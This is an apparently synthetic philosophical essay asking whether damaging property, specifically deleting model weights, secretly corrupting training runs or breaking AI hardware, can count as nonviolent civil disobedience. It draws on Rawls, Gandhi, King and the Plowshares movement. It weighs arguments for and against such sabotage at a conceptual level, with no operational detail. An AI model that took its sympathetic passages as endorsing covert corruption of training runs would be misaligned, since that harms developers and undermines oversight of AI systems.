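# Property damage, nonviolence and the disruption of AI development

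## Nonviolence in civil disobedience, and what there is to damage in AI

Civil disobedience is a deliberate, principled breach of law meant to change a law, a policy or a practice. Familiar examples include Gandhi's Salt March against British rule in India and the sit-ins at whites-only lunch counters in the American South. Most definitions also require the act to be public and nonviolent. Protesters who sit quietly at a counter clearly meet the nonviolence condition and those who throw punches clearly do not, but philosophers have argued since the 1960s about those who damage property without harming people.

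Suppose someone who believes that advanced AI endangers the public destroys part of an AI system, perhaps the only saved copy of a half-trained model, and hurts nobody. Whether the act was nonviolent depends largely on what counts as violence. It also depends partly on what the person destroyed, which in AI may well be a file rather than a machine.

### Why civil disobedience is supposed to be nonviolent

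The American philosopher Hugo Adam Bedau made nonviolence part of the concept in his 1961 article "On Civil Disobedience". Adams recounts in *Uncivil Disobedience* that Bedau thought the pun on "civil" was essential, meaning that civil disobedience concerns citizens and public life and is also polite. Adams objects that puns are not arguments, and the objection seems fair.

John Rawls, the American political philosopher whose account became the standard one, drew on Bedau and did supply an argument. *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, reprinted from his book *A Theory of Justice* (1971), defines civil disobedience as "a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually done to change a law or a government policy. He was writing about a nearly just democracy, where protesters accept the system as a whole but object to something within it. In his account, protesters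 can break a different law from the one they oppose. Someone who wrecks a company's computers to protest weak AI regulation, for example, presumably has no quarrel with the law against wrecking computers.

Rawls required nonviolence mainly because he saw civil disobedience as a way of addressing people. Like a public speaker, the protester appeals to the majority's sense of justice and tells them that they are violating principles they themselves hold. Violence likely to injure people is incompatible with this appeal. Rawls did not object to force as such, and he allowed that forceful resistance might come later if the appeal failed. An appeal "may warn and admonish" without being a threat, but a threat gives the audience a reason to listen other than their sense of justice.

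Rawls also argued for nonviolence as a way of showing respect for law. The civil disobedient breaks a law but shows respect for law in general by acting openly, avoiding violence and accepting the penalty. Rawls compared this to putting down a bond, because it helps convince other people, who cannot see the protester's motive, that it is sincere.

Neither reason settles whether civil disobedience may include property damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* notes that Rawls does not mention property damage, and his wording supports either view. He wrote that civil disobedience avoids violence "especially against persons", which suggests that violence can also be against something other than persons. Yet the acts he went on to rule out are those "likely to injure and to hurt", which does not describe damage to a hard drive. He added that interfering with other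 people's civil liberties tends to obscure what the protester is doing. Property damage does not fit easily under this point. Rawls treats denying a minority the right to own property as a plain injustice, but smashing a corporation's machine does not deny the corporation the right to own machines.

Rawls's reason for excluding violence is probably a better guide than his wording. If violence is ruled out because it obscures the message, then property damage should be judged by whether it does the same. Critics of Rawls have made this argument. For example, protesters who vandalise a Confederate monument, a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, make clear what they oppose.

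Other lawbreakers want to stop an activity rather than send the public a message. *Political Disobedience* argues that disobedience aimed at obstructing a harmful use of power is a separate category, which the usual view of protest as public address leaves out. Sabotage, meaning damage or interference intended to stop an activity directly, usually belongs in this category, whether or not it also carries a message. Rawls also recognized such people, whom he called militants. He noted that they may try to escape punishment because they do not trust the courts, and said that their action is "surely justified" in certain circumstances, which he declined to discuss.

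### Violent, civil and justified

That concession matters because people who argue about property damage tend to treat three questions as one, though the answers can differ: whether the act was violent, whether it was civil disobedience, and whether it was justified.

In a 1976 article that Bedau reprinted in *Civil Disobedience in Focus*, John Morreall gives the example of a man in the United States of the 1850s who knocks down a slaveowner about to catch a runaway, letting the runaway escape. The man plainly acted violently, but Morreall argues that he was also plainly justified, and that the act could count as civil disobedience because it openly defied an immoral law that required citizens to help catch runaways. Adams accepts that such an attack can be right, but on his account it is not civil disobedience. He thinks civil disobedience expresses a commitment to continuing to live together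 in one political community, and that attacking a person contradicts this by treating the person as an obstacle to overpower.

Civil disobedience can also serve a cause that many people find repellent. Adams cites the sit-ins of March 2016 in Pakistan in support of Mumtaz Qadri, whom the state had hanged for murdering a provincial governor. He thinks they clearly count as civil disobedience, whether or not they were justified.

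The legal philosopher Joseph Raz wrote in *The Authority of Law* (1979) that even if violent acts cannot, by definition, count as civil disobedience, this linguistic point "cannot prove the wrongness of my action". Whether ruining a company's AI model counts as civil disobedience does not settle whether there is a moral case for it.

The label matters mostly because other people act on it. Marcou (2021), in *Violence, Communication, and Civil Disobedience*, points out that the public tends to regard civil disobedience as a legitimate form of dissent, and that courts sometimes treat it with sympathy. The word "violent" has the opposite effect, so everyone involved has a motive to broaden or narrow its meaning. For this reason the philosopher Robin Celikates, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubts that a fixed category of nonviolence is much use. That goes too far, because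 critics need a reasonably firm meaning to point out when officials misuse the word.

An opponent of AI would have some difficulty justifying civil disobedience even before the question of nonviolence arose. Rawls presumed that civil disobedience should target clear and substantial injustices, such as denying a minority the vote. He was wary of using it in disputes that depend on "theoretical and speculative beliefs" and masses of statistics, because protesters in such disputes have trouble convincing others of their good faith. He had economic policy in mind, but his caution also applies, at least as a presumption, to forecasts that future AI systems will kill large numbers of people, since these too rest on theory and disputed evidence. He allowed that extreme cases might override such presumptions, and the people who most fear AI would say that theirs is one.

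### Narrow and broad definitions of violence

Defenders of property damage prefer a narrow definition of violence as physical force that injures someone or risks injuring someone. Smashing an unattended computer is nonviolent under this definition, as long as it puts nobody in danger.

A narrow definition of violence does not always exclude property damage. Marcou, drawing on English criminal law, defines violence as force that is intended to cause harm or recklessly risks it, so carelessness is not enough. On his view, the protesters who threw stuffed animals at police in Quebec in 2001 were nonviolent, because they chose a missile that could not hurt anyone. But he deliberately allows that force against property can count as violence, and argues that some violence of this kind is compatible with civil disobedience, provided that it does not endanger people and that the damage itself expresses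 a political message.

For Adams, to act violently is to act forcefully and aggressively. An angry man who punches a wall acts violently even if he harms nothing and violates nobody's rights, while a slow, subtle poisoner does terrible harm without acting violently. By this standard, taking a hammer to a row of computers is violent, but quietly deleting everything stored on them probably is not. This distinction is odd if one cares about what the owner loses, but Adams would answer that the concept of violence is not meant to measure loss, and he treats harm and injustice as separate charges.

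A broad definition makes violence a matter of violating rights, and Morreall gives the clearest version of it. A person has rights to her body, her own decisions and the products of her labour, and one can do violence to her by violating any of them. Strictly speaking, nobody does violence to a thing. Throwing rocks through the windows of a neighbour's new car is violent because it violates the neighbour's rights, but doing the same to a junked car at the dump isn't, because it violates no one's. Trivial violations don't count either, so destroying one match from a matchbook isn't violent, while destroying someone's whole winter supply of firewood is.

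Applied to AI, this means that wiping out months of a company's work is violence against the people who own it or made it, and that wrecking a discarded machine is not. But if violating someone's freedom to decide is violence, then so is sitting on a railway line to stop a troop train, or occupying an office until the management gives in. Morreall accepted this. He thought these rights were only *prima facie* rights, meaning they hold unless a stronger moral claim defeats them. Protesters against the Vietnam War who poured blood on draft files violated the government's right to its records, but in his view the right of people in Vietnam to stay alive took precedence.

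Marcou's complaint is that a definition like this finds violence nearly everywhere, depending on how long a list of rights one starts with. He points to a German ruling of 1969, the Laepple case, in which a court held that protesters who sat down in a road had used violence against the driver they stopped. (The German word, *Gewalt*, can also mean force or power, which did not help.)

Anyone who wants to condemn property damage as violent under the broad definition therefore has two options. They can accept that the lunch-counter sit-ins were violent too, in which case calling something violent no longer condemns it much. Or they can say that only some rights violations count as violence, in which case they need to defend the distinction. There may be a reason for it, but calling property damage violent doesn't give one.

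None of these definitions depends on how much suffering an act causes. Raz gave the example of a strike by ambulance drivers, which may be lawful and involve no force, yet have much more severe consequences than many violent acts. Marcou adds that a punch that misses is violent but harms no one. Raz concluded that only a pacifist can reject political violence absolutely. He still thought that violence does direct harm, encourages others to use it in worse causes and antagonises potential allies, and he hoped to see it only very rarely.

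Raz prefers to ask about harm rather than violence. Marcou objects that "harm" is just as contested a term and that ordinary sit-ins and road blockades cause some of it. Marcou's objection seems right about the definition of civil disobedience, but harm still seems to be most of what matters in judging whether an act was justified. Suppose a protester remotely deletes software that a hospital relies on. The act is nonviolent in the narrow sense, since the protester has used no force and struck nobody, but patients could die.

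### What AI development consists of

Most of these examples involve objects that are easy to picture, such as a car, a draft file or a railway line. AI development involves some objects like these, and many that are harder to picture.

A large AI model, like those behind today's chatbots, is a very long list of numbers called weights. When a user types a question, a program computes the answer by combining the question with the weights through an enormous amount of multiplication and addition. Developers produce the weights in a training run, a long computation in which the model learns from data, rather than choosing them by hand.

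The data are mostly text, along with images, recordings and computer code. Much of the material comes from the internet, and people write or grade some of it for training. Developers put a lot of effort into filtering it because a model picks up the patterns in its training data. The code consists of the programs that prepare the data, train the model and run it afterward.

In the main phase of training a language model, the program takes a passage from the data, has the model predict each next word or piece of a word, and measures how wrong the predictions were. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Each step replaces *w* with *w* − *η*∇*L*, where *w* is the weights, *L* is the error, ∇*L* is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and *η* is a small number that sets the step size. The program repeats this a huge number of times,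 which takes weeks or months for the largest models.

Machines fail during a computation that long, so the program regularly saves a copy of the current weights, called a checkpoint, from which work can resume after a breakdown. The product is a file containing the final weights, usually after further training to make the model useful and better behaved. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Almost all the cost lies in working out the weights, and copying them afterward costs next to nothing.

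The computation runs on specialised chips that do many multiplications at once, and a big training run uses thousands of them together. The chips are housed in data centres, large buildings with heavy-duty power supplies and cooling, where technicians and guards work. Many data centres also serve customers who have nothing to do with AI.

Property damage, in the sense relevant to this debate, means destroying or impairing something that belongs to someone else, and data and software count. The idea that a protest can take place entirely inside computers is not new. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars already disagree about whether volunteers who flood a website with requests until it stops responding are holding a "virtual sit-in". They also disagree about whether the security costs that such protests impose on the target breach the nonviolence condition. Those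 protests mostly interrupt a service, however, and the service comes back. Damage to AI development could be more lasting, and it could take three forms:

- Deletion destroys code, data, checkpoints or weights and leaves the machines intact.
- Corrupting a training run means secretly altering the data, code or settings so that the resulting model is spoiled.
- Hardware damage breaks the chips, the equipment around them or the building that houses them.

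Hardware damage looks most like what people ordinarily call violence. Corruption looks least like it, and uncomfortably resembles the case of Adams's slow poisoner. Even setting violence aside, corruption fits Rawls's picture worst, because someone whose act depends on secrecy addresses nobody while carrying it out. These appearances are a bad guide to how the three compare morally.

### The main answers

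Many scholars, along with the authorities and much of the public, regard destroying property as a kind of violence. They usually argue that property is an extension of its owner, or that people who begin by breaking things may go on to hurt someone. Gene Sharp, the American theorist of nonviolent action, and the philosopher Candice Delmas treat property damage as neither violent nor nonviolent and judge it separately.

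Other writers count property damage as nonviolent if it is minor and clearly tied to the protester's message. Their model is the Plowshares movement, whose members have hammered on the nose cones of nuclear warheads and then waited for the police. Andreas Malm, a Swedish writer on climate politics, goes beyond symbolic damage and defends sabotage of the equipment that burns and carries fossil fuels, as long as it doesn't harm people. His argument has an obvious extension to AI.

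Another argument for damaging property does not depend on protest. Most people think that one may damage an attacker's property to save the victim's life. If building a certain AI system threatens lives, then destroying it might be defence of others, and whether the act was civil would hardly matter. The argument holds only if the threat is real and fairly close and the damage would avert it. An isolated act against one developer, when several others are building the same thing, may well fail to avert the threat even if everything the person responsible believes about AI is true.

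## The view that damaging property breaks nonviolence

On the strict view, destroying property breaks the nonviolence condition. Some defenders of this view say the destruction is itself violence, while others say only that it falls short of nonviolent action. The first claim is much harder to defend.

### Damage as a kind of violence

People who call property damage violence usually point to the owner's tie to the property or the danger of worse to come. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds both reasons in a passage by the English philosopher John Locke. Locke argued in 1690 that a man may lawfully kill a thief who has neither hurt him nor shown any wish to take his life. He reasoned that the thief has used force to get the man into his power, and that the man has no reason to suppose that someone who would take his liberty would stop there.

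This is sound enough about robbers, since a person facing one has seconds to decide and cannot know how far he will go. But Locke's inference depends on the confrontation, not the money. Someone who deletes a company's files from another city has nobody in their power, and the staff who find the files missing have no reason to fear for their lives. The argument does cover some property damage, such as when a crowd smashes its way into an office where people are working, but that would count as threatening people under almost any definition.

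The idea that property extends the person is more promising. Locke held that people come to own things by mixing their labour with them. If someone burns the only manuscript of a novel, the novelist loses the years she put into it, and engineers who had spent a year on an AI model might reasonably feel the same about its deletion. But a family's home matters to the family in a way that a rack of computers doesn't matter to the shareholders of the company that owns it, most of whom have never seen it. If damaging property is violence because property extends its owner, then damaging property with little connection to anyone is hardly violence.

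The encyclopedia nevertheless lists several writers who exclude all property damage. They include Abe Fortas, who took this view in 1968 while he was a justice of the US Supreme Court, and the political theorist William Smith. Another is Tom Regan, a philosopher who spent his career arguing for animal rights and so shared at least some aims with the activists who broke into laboratories.

Perhaps the best reason for such a strict rule is that people can easily follow it, even in a tense crowd of strangers. In *Questions for the Movement*, an essay on property damage in peace campaigns, Johnson describes a 1998 protest against a US Army training school at Fort Benning in Georgia. The organisers planned a mass trespass and asked everyone who took part to promise not to damage property, so nobody had to decide whether a particular fence was an extension of a person.

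But this only gives a campaign a reason to ban damage. It doesn't show that damage is violent, since campaigns also ban many nonviolent things. James Lawson, who trained students for the Nashville lunch-counter sit-ins, didn't want them to exchange harsh words with the police either.

### Neither violent nor nonviolent

In a pamphlet on alternatives to war, Gene Sharp restricts the word "violence" to physical violence meant to injure or kill people, and action that depends on the threat of it. The definition leaves out property, so wrecking an unoccupied machine isn't violence in this sense. Sharp adds that he isn't using the word as a term of moral or political opinion.

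Sharp did not conclude that wrecking machines is nonviolent action. He saw nonviolent action as a particular way of fighting, and avoiding violence was only part of it. Shoplifting doesn't injure anyone either, but people wouldn't normally call it nonviolent action. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Sharp compares nonviolent action to war because it matches one side's forces against the other's and requires strategy and discipline. It works through protest, noncooperation and intervention, and is overwhelmingly carried out by groups or masses of people.

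Delmas thinks property damage has features of both violence and nonviolence but doesn't fully fit either, so it can't be civil disobedience on the standard account. She calls it uncivil disobedience, meaning principled lawbreaking that lacks one or more of the usual marks of civility, and she believes some uncivil disobedience is justified.

This view depends on how one reads the nonviolence condition. If the condition only forbids violence, it allows damage that is neither violent nor nonviolent. To rule out such damage, one has to explain why civil disobedients must do more than refrain from violence.

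The Gandhian explanation is that nonviolent protesters take the suffering on themselves. Carolyn Bninski, an activist whom Johnson quotes, described nonviolence as accepting suffering so that others "will be won over to the righteousness of your cause." Protesters who wreck a machine impose a loss on its owner, unlike those who sat at segregated lunch counters and took the blows themselves.

Nonviolent campaigns also cost their opponents money, so the contrast with property damage isn't quite so sharp. Brian Martin (2001), in *Nonviolence versus Capitalism*, points out that a boycott can bankrupt a business, which is far worse for the owner than a few broken windows. A defender of the strict view could answer that a boycotter only withholds purchases the owner was never entitled to, while a window-breaker destroys something the owner already has. That seems to be a real moral difference,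 but it concerns rights and has little to do with violence.

### Gandhi and the railways

Gandhi thought sabotage was violence, and he had to say so repeatedly after 1942 because some of his colleagues had decided it was not.

On 8 August that year, at a meeting in Bombay, he launched the Quit India movement, which demanded that Britain leave India. He told his listeners to do nothing secretly and called secrecy a sin. Within a day the government had jailed almost the entire leadership of the Congress, the main independence party, as UCLA's *Quit India* recounts. Widespread attacks on railway stations, telegraph offices and government buildings followed.

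With the leaders in prison, other people had to decide what nonviolence allowed. *Aftermath of August*, a polemic that India's Communists addressed to the Congress after the war, collects some of their answers. (The Communists had opposed the sabotage because they thought it would help Japan invade, so they had an interest in showing that Gandhi opposed it too.) A bulletin in Bombay called for "non-violent sabotage" of British railways, shipping and telegraphs. Kishorelal Mashruwala, a trusted associate of Gandhi's, wrote in Gandhi's weekly paper, *Harijan*, that nobody could object to cutting wires, removing rails or destroying small bridges in such a struggle if people took precautions to protect life. In a circular, another senior Congressman, Pattabhi Sitaramayya, neither prohibited nor encouraged cutting telegraph wires, but told people not to remove rails. His distinction was reasonable,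 because removing a rail can kill a trainload of passengers, while cutting a wire delays messages.

Gandhi repudiated both. Writing to the government from detention in 1943, he praised Mashruwala as a colleague who carried nonviolence to an extreme, but declined to defend what he had written. In 1945 he published the instructions he had drafted on the eve of the movement, which asked railway and postal workers not to join even a one-day strike. He is therefore very unlikely to have wanted anyone to tear up railway track. In a press statement of February 1946, included in *The Collected Works of Mahatma Gandhi*, he said that Mashruwala and others had "misinterpreted non-violence" in their impatience, and that this showed how delicate an instrument it was.

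He gave his reasons in *Sabotage and Secrecy*, a conversation that *Harijan* printed the same month. A friend asked whether government property belonged to him, as a member of the nation, and was therefore his to destroy. Gandhi replied that under British rule it did not belong to the nation, and that it would make no difference if it did. Even a national government could not last a day if everybody claimed the right to destroy bridges and roads because they disapproved of something it did. He added that the evil was in men, not in bridges, so blowing up a bridge would leave the men as they were and provoke something worse.

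That spring, in *Non-violence and the Indian Crisis*, Gandhi (1946) answered people who said they would destroy the enemy's property but never kill him. He wrote that the British had brought hardly any property with them, so Indians, including the innocent, would have to pay for whatever the saboteurs destroyed. He considered this slow torture, no better than ordinary violence, and thought that people who found it too slow would go back to killing.

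Of these arguments, people who fear AI have most reason to resist the one about bridges. A bridge is harmless in itself and would be just as useful in a free India, whereas they think an advanced AI model could be dangerous whoever owned it. Gandhi had made a similar distinction in May 1942, when Indians were debating what to destroy ahead of a Japanese invasion. He wrote that he would destroy munitions factories but not flour mills or textile factories. An AI model doesn't clearly belong in either group, because many people use such models for ordinary work and some critics expect their successors to be deadly. But his point about men also applies to AI, because the people who built a deleted model still know how to build another.

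Gandhi's objection to secrecy is harder to answer. The friend suggested that secrecy was acceptable if the person was ready to face the consequences afterwards. Gandhi replied that secrecy builds a wall of protection around oneself, and that nonviolence does without such protection. He also had a political reason, which he put most clearly in the press statement. Millions of people cannot go underground, so in an underground movement a select few try to deliver freedom to everyone else, which he called spoon-feeding. Someone who secretly corrupts a training run to protect humanity is doing much the same, because the people they mean to protect have no say in it and may never learn that it happened.

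Gandhi was less sure about the results of sabotage. He said that it had delayed independence, but also that India had advanced through every form of struggle, including the upheaval of August 1942. He could not test how much faster India would have advanced without the sabotage. He also did not condemn the people who did it, and said that doing nothing in the face of organised violence would have been cowardice. The American pacifist Dave Dellinger took a similar view in 1970, in a passage that Johnson quotes. He argued that believers in nonviolence may criticise a violent rebellion and propose something better, but that calling for the rebels' punishment is against the spirit of nonviolence.

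### What King said

Both sides quote Martin Luther King, the American civil rights leader, with some justification. Mother Jones' *Here's What Martin Luther King Jr. Really Thought About Urban Riots* (2015) reproduces a passage in which he calls the riots in American cities "a special form of violence". He said the rioters mainly wanted to shock white society, and did so by abusing property rights because they knew it cherished property above people. Looting was their main activity, he said, and looters often did not even want what they took.

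King therefore seems to have been willing to call attacks on property violent, but he thought they were less bad than attacks on people. *mlk on riots and property destruction* (2012) reproduces a passage in which he observed that a handful of rioters had fired guns, mostly to intimidate, and that all the others had targeted property. He knew that many people winced at this distinction and held property and persons equally sacred. "My views are not so rigid," he wrote. He considered life sacred, whereas property was there to serve life and had "no personal being", however many rights people gave it.

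William Scheuerman's *Politically Motivated Property Damage* (2021) draws on King to argue that we should not equate damage to property with violence against persons. This is a fair use of King, as long as it isn't taken to mean that he endorsed property damage. He continued to call riots "socially destructive and self-defeating", even in the speech that gave The Week's *A riot is the language of the unheard* its title, where he blamed them on the country's failure to hear the Black poor.

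### Whether damage leads to violence

Much of the case against property damage concerns what tends to follow it. These arguments don't depend on how violence is defined, so they could be right even if property damage isn't violence.

Owners and police may answer property damage with force, as they often did in India in 1942. *Clashes with Police*, a newspaper report from late August, described one death and three injuries when crowds tried to cut a railway embankment. Police also fired on demonstrators at a police station, killing two. In Benares, sixteen people were injured when police drove off a crowd of a thousand that had tried to attack the railway and police stations.

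But police also use force against people who break nothing. According to *Aftermath of August*, they had already used clubs and guns on people who gathered to protest against the arrests. If a violent response made a protest violent, the sit-ins would count as violent too, which can't be right. The argument is stronger as advice. In a 1986 organisers' manual, the War Resisters League, an American pacifist group, warned that property destruction could escalate a struggle "to a level where we may lose control." Johnson adds that the danger depends a good deal on how many people are present. A handful of people who damage a chosen object on their own threaten public safety much less than a handful who do it during a mass demonstration, where the police may charge everyone.

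Another argument is that damage can injure people by accident. In *Property Damage, Violence, Nonviolent Action, and Strategy*, Tom Hastings (2020) thinks this risk depends on the kind of damage. Hastings teaches conflict resolution at Portland State University and has three convictions for property destruction at a US military site, all for acts he regards as nonviolent. He treats arson and explosives differently because the people who use them cannot control the fire or explosion afterwards, and it is hard to guarantee that nobody will be hurt.

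He adds that fire and explosions have much the same effects as violence, even when they hurt nobody. They frighten people away from joining the campaign and draw media coverage away from it. They also make the public more willing to let officials restore order by any means, and make the security forces more united and obedient. This last effect matters because many nonviolent campaigns hope some police or soldiers will eventually refuse orders.

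Hastings's distinction is persuasive, but it supports a rule against fire and explosives, not against all damage. It also seems to cover some other kinds of damage, such as damage from a computer virus, because the person who releases the virus cannot control where it goes either.

Martin has a subtler version of the worry, that the line may shift. Activists who think it acceptable to destroy an unoccupied boat may go on to destroy a building that is only probably unoccupied, which could hurt someone inside. This is a more plausible form of Locke's suspicion about the thief, because it concerns how people change when they get used to taking risks. Martin gives no figures on how often this happens, so it is better treated as a known hazard than as a prediction about any particular group.

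### Whether the public sees violence

The remaining practical argument is that the public regards property damage as violence, so protesters who commit it will look violent whatever they think of themselves. George Lakey, an American writer on nonviolent action whom Johnson quotes, accepted this even though he thought the public's definition might be irrational. He wrote that destroying something widely hated can show courage, especially if the protesters wait openly for arrest, but that people who don't hate the object mostly notice the destruction. He added that the public sometimes comes round during a long campaign, as it did with women's suffrage.

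Lakey's test poses a problem for anyone considering damaging AI systems. Many people distrust AI companies, but many of them also use the products, and most have never seen a data centre and wouldn't recognise one. Surveys and experiments are needed to estimate how much support such acts would lose.

Public opinion may be a poor guide to what violence is, though. Martin describes a survey of more than a thousand American men from the early 1970s. More than half said that burning draft cards was violence, and more than half said that police shooting looters was not. The researchers concluded that American men tended to call dissent violent when they thought the dissenters were undesirable people.

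If the public uses the word "violence" this way, a campaign has a practical reason to worry about the public's definition but no reason to accept it. A movement that accepted it in 1970 would have had to classify burning a draft card as more violent than a policeman shooting someone for stealing a television.

### How sabotage changes a campaign

Martin considers sabotage a borderline case. He doesn't think calling it "violence" would settle much, so he asks how it changes a nonviolent campaign.

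His main concern is that sabotage limits participation. Saboteurs usually have to plan in secret, because their opponents would stop them if they knew, so only a few people can take part, while thousands can join a strike or a march. Hastings's experience suggests that secrecy can be partial. Before one of his acts, he worked through the plan with the eighteen people who led the wider campaign. They began deeply divided, but after two days they had a plan that all of them liked. The campaign's leaders therefore shared in the decision, though most of the public had no part in it.

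Martin also asks whether a campaign's methods resemble the society it wants. Sabotage almost always fails this test, because it is hard to imagine a good society in which sabotage is routine. Gandhi would have agreed, but this objection seems weaker than the one about participation, because hunger strikes would fail the same test.

Activists who use sabotage and deception also risk becoming like their opponents. Armies and police forces use both as standard methods and are usually better at them, and activists may find themselves in a contest of dirty tricks. Martin suggests asking whether it would be acceptable for the other side to use the same technique. Damaging weapons passes this test, because most peace activists would be delighted if somebody else destroyed weapons. Spreading a computer virus fails it, because losing files can be catastrophic for activists as well as for corporations.

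This test is useful in the case of AI. Campaigners who want to halt all advanced AI development might sincerely welcome anyone deleting any company's most powerful model, even one built by people they like. But a general practice of wiping the computers of organisations one considers dangerous would be a disaster for the campaigners, since many people consider protest groups dangerous. The result depends on how broadly one describes the technique, and the test provides no way to choose between descriptions.

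Martin thinks that the amount of physical damage matters much less than what is lost. Deleting a file disturbs a few atoms, he writes, but deleting an important one may have more effect than blowing up a shipping terminal. Despite his worries about sabotage, he does not rule it out. He thinks campaigns should judge it collectively, by the same standards as every other method, and warns against rejecting it only because people call it violence against property.

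### Draft cards, crosses and windows

Critics of the strict view object that it puts very different acts into one class. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts burning one's own draft card to protest against conscription with burning a cross to intimidate Black or Jewish Americans. Someone who calls both violent because both destroy property misses that burning the cross is wrong because it intimidates people.

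This example is a little unfair, because neither burning a cross nor burning a draft card need damage anyone else's property. People who burn crosses can bring their own, and a draft card, though the government issued it, was the holder's to carry. Cross-burning is violent because it threatens the people who see it. Sharp's narrow definition of violence already covers this, since it includes action that depends on the threat of injury. A defender of the strict view can also call cross-burning violent because of the threat, without a theory of property.

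The encyclopedia also makes a more difficult comparison, between a Yale University janitor who in 2016 smashed a stained-glass window showing enslaved people in a cotton field and looters who smash shop windows to steal the goods. Both break someone else's glass, so on the strict view both are violent.

One reply is that the nonviolence condition is only meant to sort acts that can be civil disobedience from those that can't, without ranking them. The category of violent acts can be useful even though it includes both shoves and murders, which nobody thinks are equally bad. On this view, the janitor and the looter both acted violently, but the looter was also greedy, while many people will forgive or even admire what the janitor did.

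The reply is logically fine, but few people hear "violent" as a neutral label. Anyone who applied the word to the janitor would have to explain each time that they didn't mean it in the ordinary way, so it might be easier to use another word.

Sharp and Delmas avoid this problem because they don't call the janitor violent. They can say that he damaged property, that this was not nonviolent action, and that whether he was right is a separate question. Scheuerman objects that a broad heading like "uncivil disobedience" covers too many different things to help much with that question. He would set preconditions for damaging property and make them stricter for some forms of damage than for others. Delmas also thinks that each kind of uncivil disobedience needs its own assessment, so the two are closer than their argument over labels suggests. But Scheuerman thinks that minor damage with a clear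 message can be nonviolent, and Delmas disagrees.

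## The Plowshares view that open, limited damage can be nonviolent

Catholic opponents of the Vietnam War acted on a view close to Scheuerman's half a century before he published it. They destroyed government property, waited at the scene for the police, and called their actions nonviolent. In 1980 some of them used the same method against nuclear weapons. The Plowshares movement grew out of this, and its members have hammered on military equipment ever since.

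### From draft files to nose cones

The method began with paperwork. During the war, local draft boards kept files on the men in their districts, and the class 1-A covered those ready for call-up. In October 1967 Philip Berrigan, a Catholic priest, and three other men poured blood over draft files in Baltimore. They explained in a press statement, printed with Berrigan's *Prison Notes*, that the "pitiful waste of American and Vietnamese blood" began in offices like that one. (A young man named Bondhus, from Big Lake, Minnesota, had spoiled his draft board's files the year before, using buckets of excrement.)

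On 17 May 1968 Berrigan raided another draft board with his brother Daniel, a Jesuit priest and poet, and seven other Catholics. They carried 378 files out of the office in Catonsville, Maryland, and burned them with a homemade version of the napalm that American aircraft were dropping on Vietnam. They recited the Lord's Prayer as the files burned, as Grimaldi (2025) notes, and made no attempt to leave. In a statement that Common Dreams (2018) reproduces, Daniel Berrigan apologised for "the burning of paper instead of children" and for angering "the orderlies in the front parlor of the charnel house", meaning the clerks.

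Other groups copied them. That September, fourteen people took files from nine draft boards in a Milwaukee office building and burned them in a nearby park (Sadowski, 2018). According to an essay in the New York Review of Books, more than sixty Americans had destroyed draft records since 1966 and then waited for arrest.

After the war the Berrigans turned to protesting nuclear weapons. On 9 September 1980 the brothers and six others entered a General Electric plant at King of Prussia, Pennsylvania. The plant made the nose cones that protect Minuteman missile warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. The eight hammered on two of the cones, poured blood on documents and prayed. They took their name from Isaiah's prophecy that people would "beat their swords into plowshares". According to Henry (2018), in *New biography of Jesuit Fr. Daniel Berrigan outlines his activism, exile*, they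 thought they had moved from civil disobedience to divine obedience.

A jury convicted the Plowshares Eight on every count in 1981, and the judge imposed sentences of up to ten years. After nearly a decade of appeals, a court replaced these with probation, taking into account the time they had served. By 2000 about 71 Plowshares actions had taken place on several continents.

### The course of a Plowshares action

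Plowshares groups usually have fewer than ten members, according to Johnson, and may spend months praying, studying and working out what each member is prepared to risk. The seven who entered the Kings Bay submarine base in 2018 had prepared for about two years.

Johnson thinks the spirit of the participants matters morally as well as practically. He believes people who break things out of desperation, or as a last resort, have no place in a nonviolent action, because campaigners whose nonviolence has stopped working should develop a better form of it. Writers on war and rebellion, by contrast, usually allow destructive methods only as a last resort.

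The group then chooses an object with an obvious connection to the wrong, such as a warplane or the casing of a warhead. Johnson contrasts this with the breaking of Starbucks and Gap windows during the Seattle protests against global trade. Most Americans didn't see those companies as a threat, so the damage looked random to them, whatever the window-breakers intended.

Plowshares activists do the damage mostly with household hammers, and often pour their own blood as well. The hammer refers to Isaiah's image of beating swords into plowshares. It can do little to abolish nuclear weapons, but it suits activists whose main purpose is to convey a message. Even this limited method can be costly, and activists with hammers have done millions in damage to aircraft. They usually leave an explanation and wait, often singing or praying, to be arrested.

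Plowshares activists treat the trial as part of the action. Hundreds of people gathered each day at the Baltimore courthouse when the Catonsville Nine stood trial in October 1968, and at one point the judge, jury, prosecutors and defendants said the Lord's Prayer together. A man who once lived in a Catholic Worker house, part of a pacifist movement that also runs shelters for the poor, told the Jesuit magazine America that the trial transcript had taught him that nonviolent protest could sometimes include destroying property. The Plowshares Eight later played themselves in a film about their own trial, with the actor Martin Sheen as the judge.

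### Four actions and their trials

In January 1996 three women from a group of ten called Seeds of Hope broke into a British Aerospace site at Warton, in the north of England, and damaged a Hawk jet with hammers. The company was about to deliver the jet to Indonesia, whose army was occupying East Timor and had killed a great many people there. The women left a video and a booklet in the cockpit and waited for the guards, but nobody noticed them, so they reported themselves from a phone in the hangar.

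Estimates of the damage range from £1.4 million to £2.5 million. A week later, police arrested a fourth woman, Angie Zelter, who had announced that she meant to do the same. All four faced charges of criminal damage or conspiracy, which carried up to ten years in prison, and spent six months in jail before the trial. They told the jury in Liverpool that they had been trying to stop the company and the government from assisting genocide. The jury acquitted them, the first acquittal in any Plowshares case. English juries give no reasons, so nobody can be sure whether the jurors accepted the legal argument or just sided with the women.

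In February 2003, weeks before the invasion of Iraq, five Catholic Workers calling themselves Pitstop Ploughshares damaged a US Navy transport aircraft at Shannon Airport in Ireland. American military flights stopped there on their way east. The prosecution charged the five with $2.5 million of criminal damage to the aircraft and €100 of damage to a hangar door. Two trials collapsed in 2005, the second because the judge had attended George W. Bush's inauguration and agreed that this could look like bias. At a third trial in 2006, the judge let the jury consider whether the five had a lawful excuse, namely that they were trying to protect lives and property in Iraq and Ireland. The jury acquitted them unanimously after four and a half hours.

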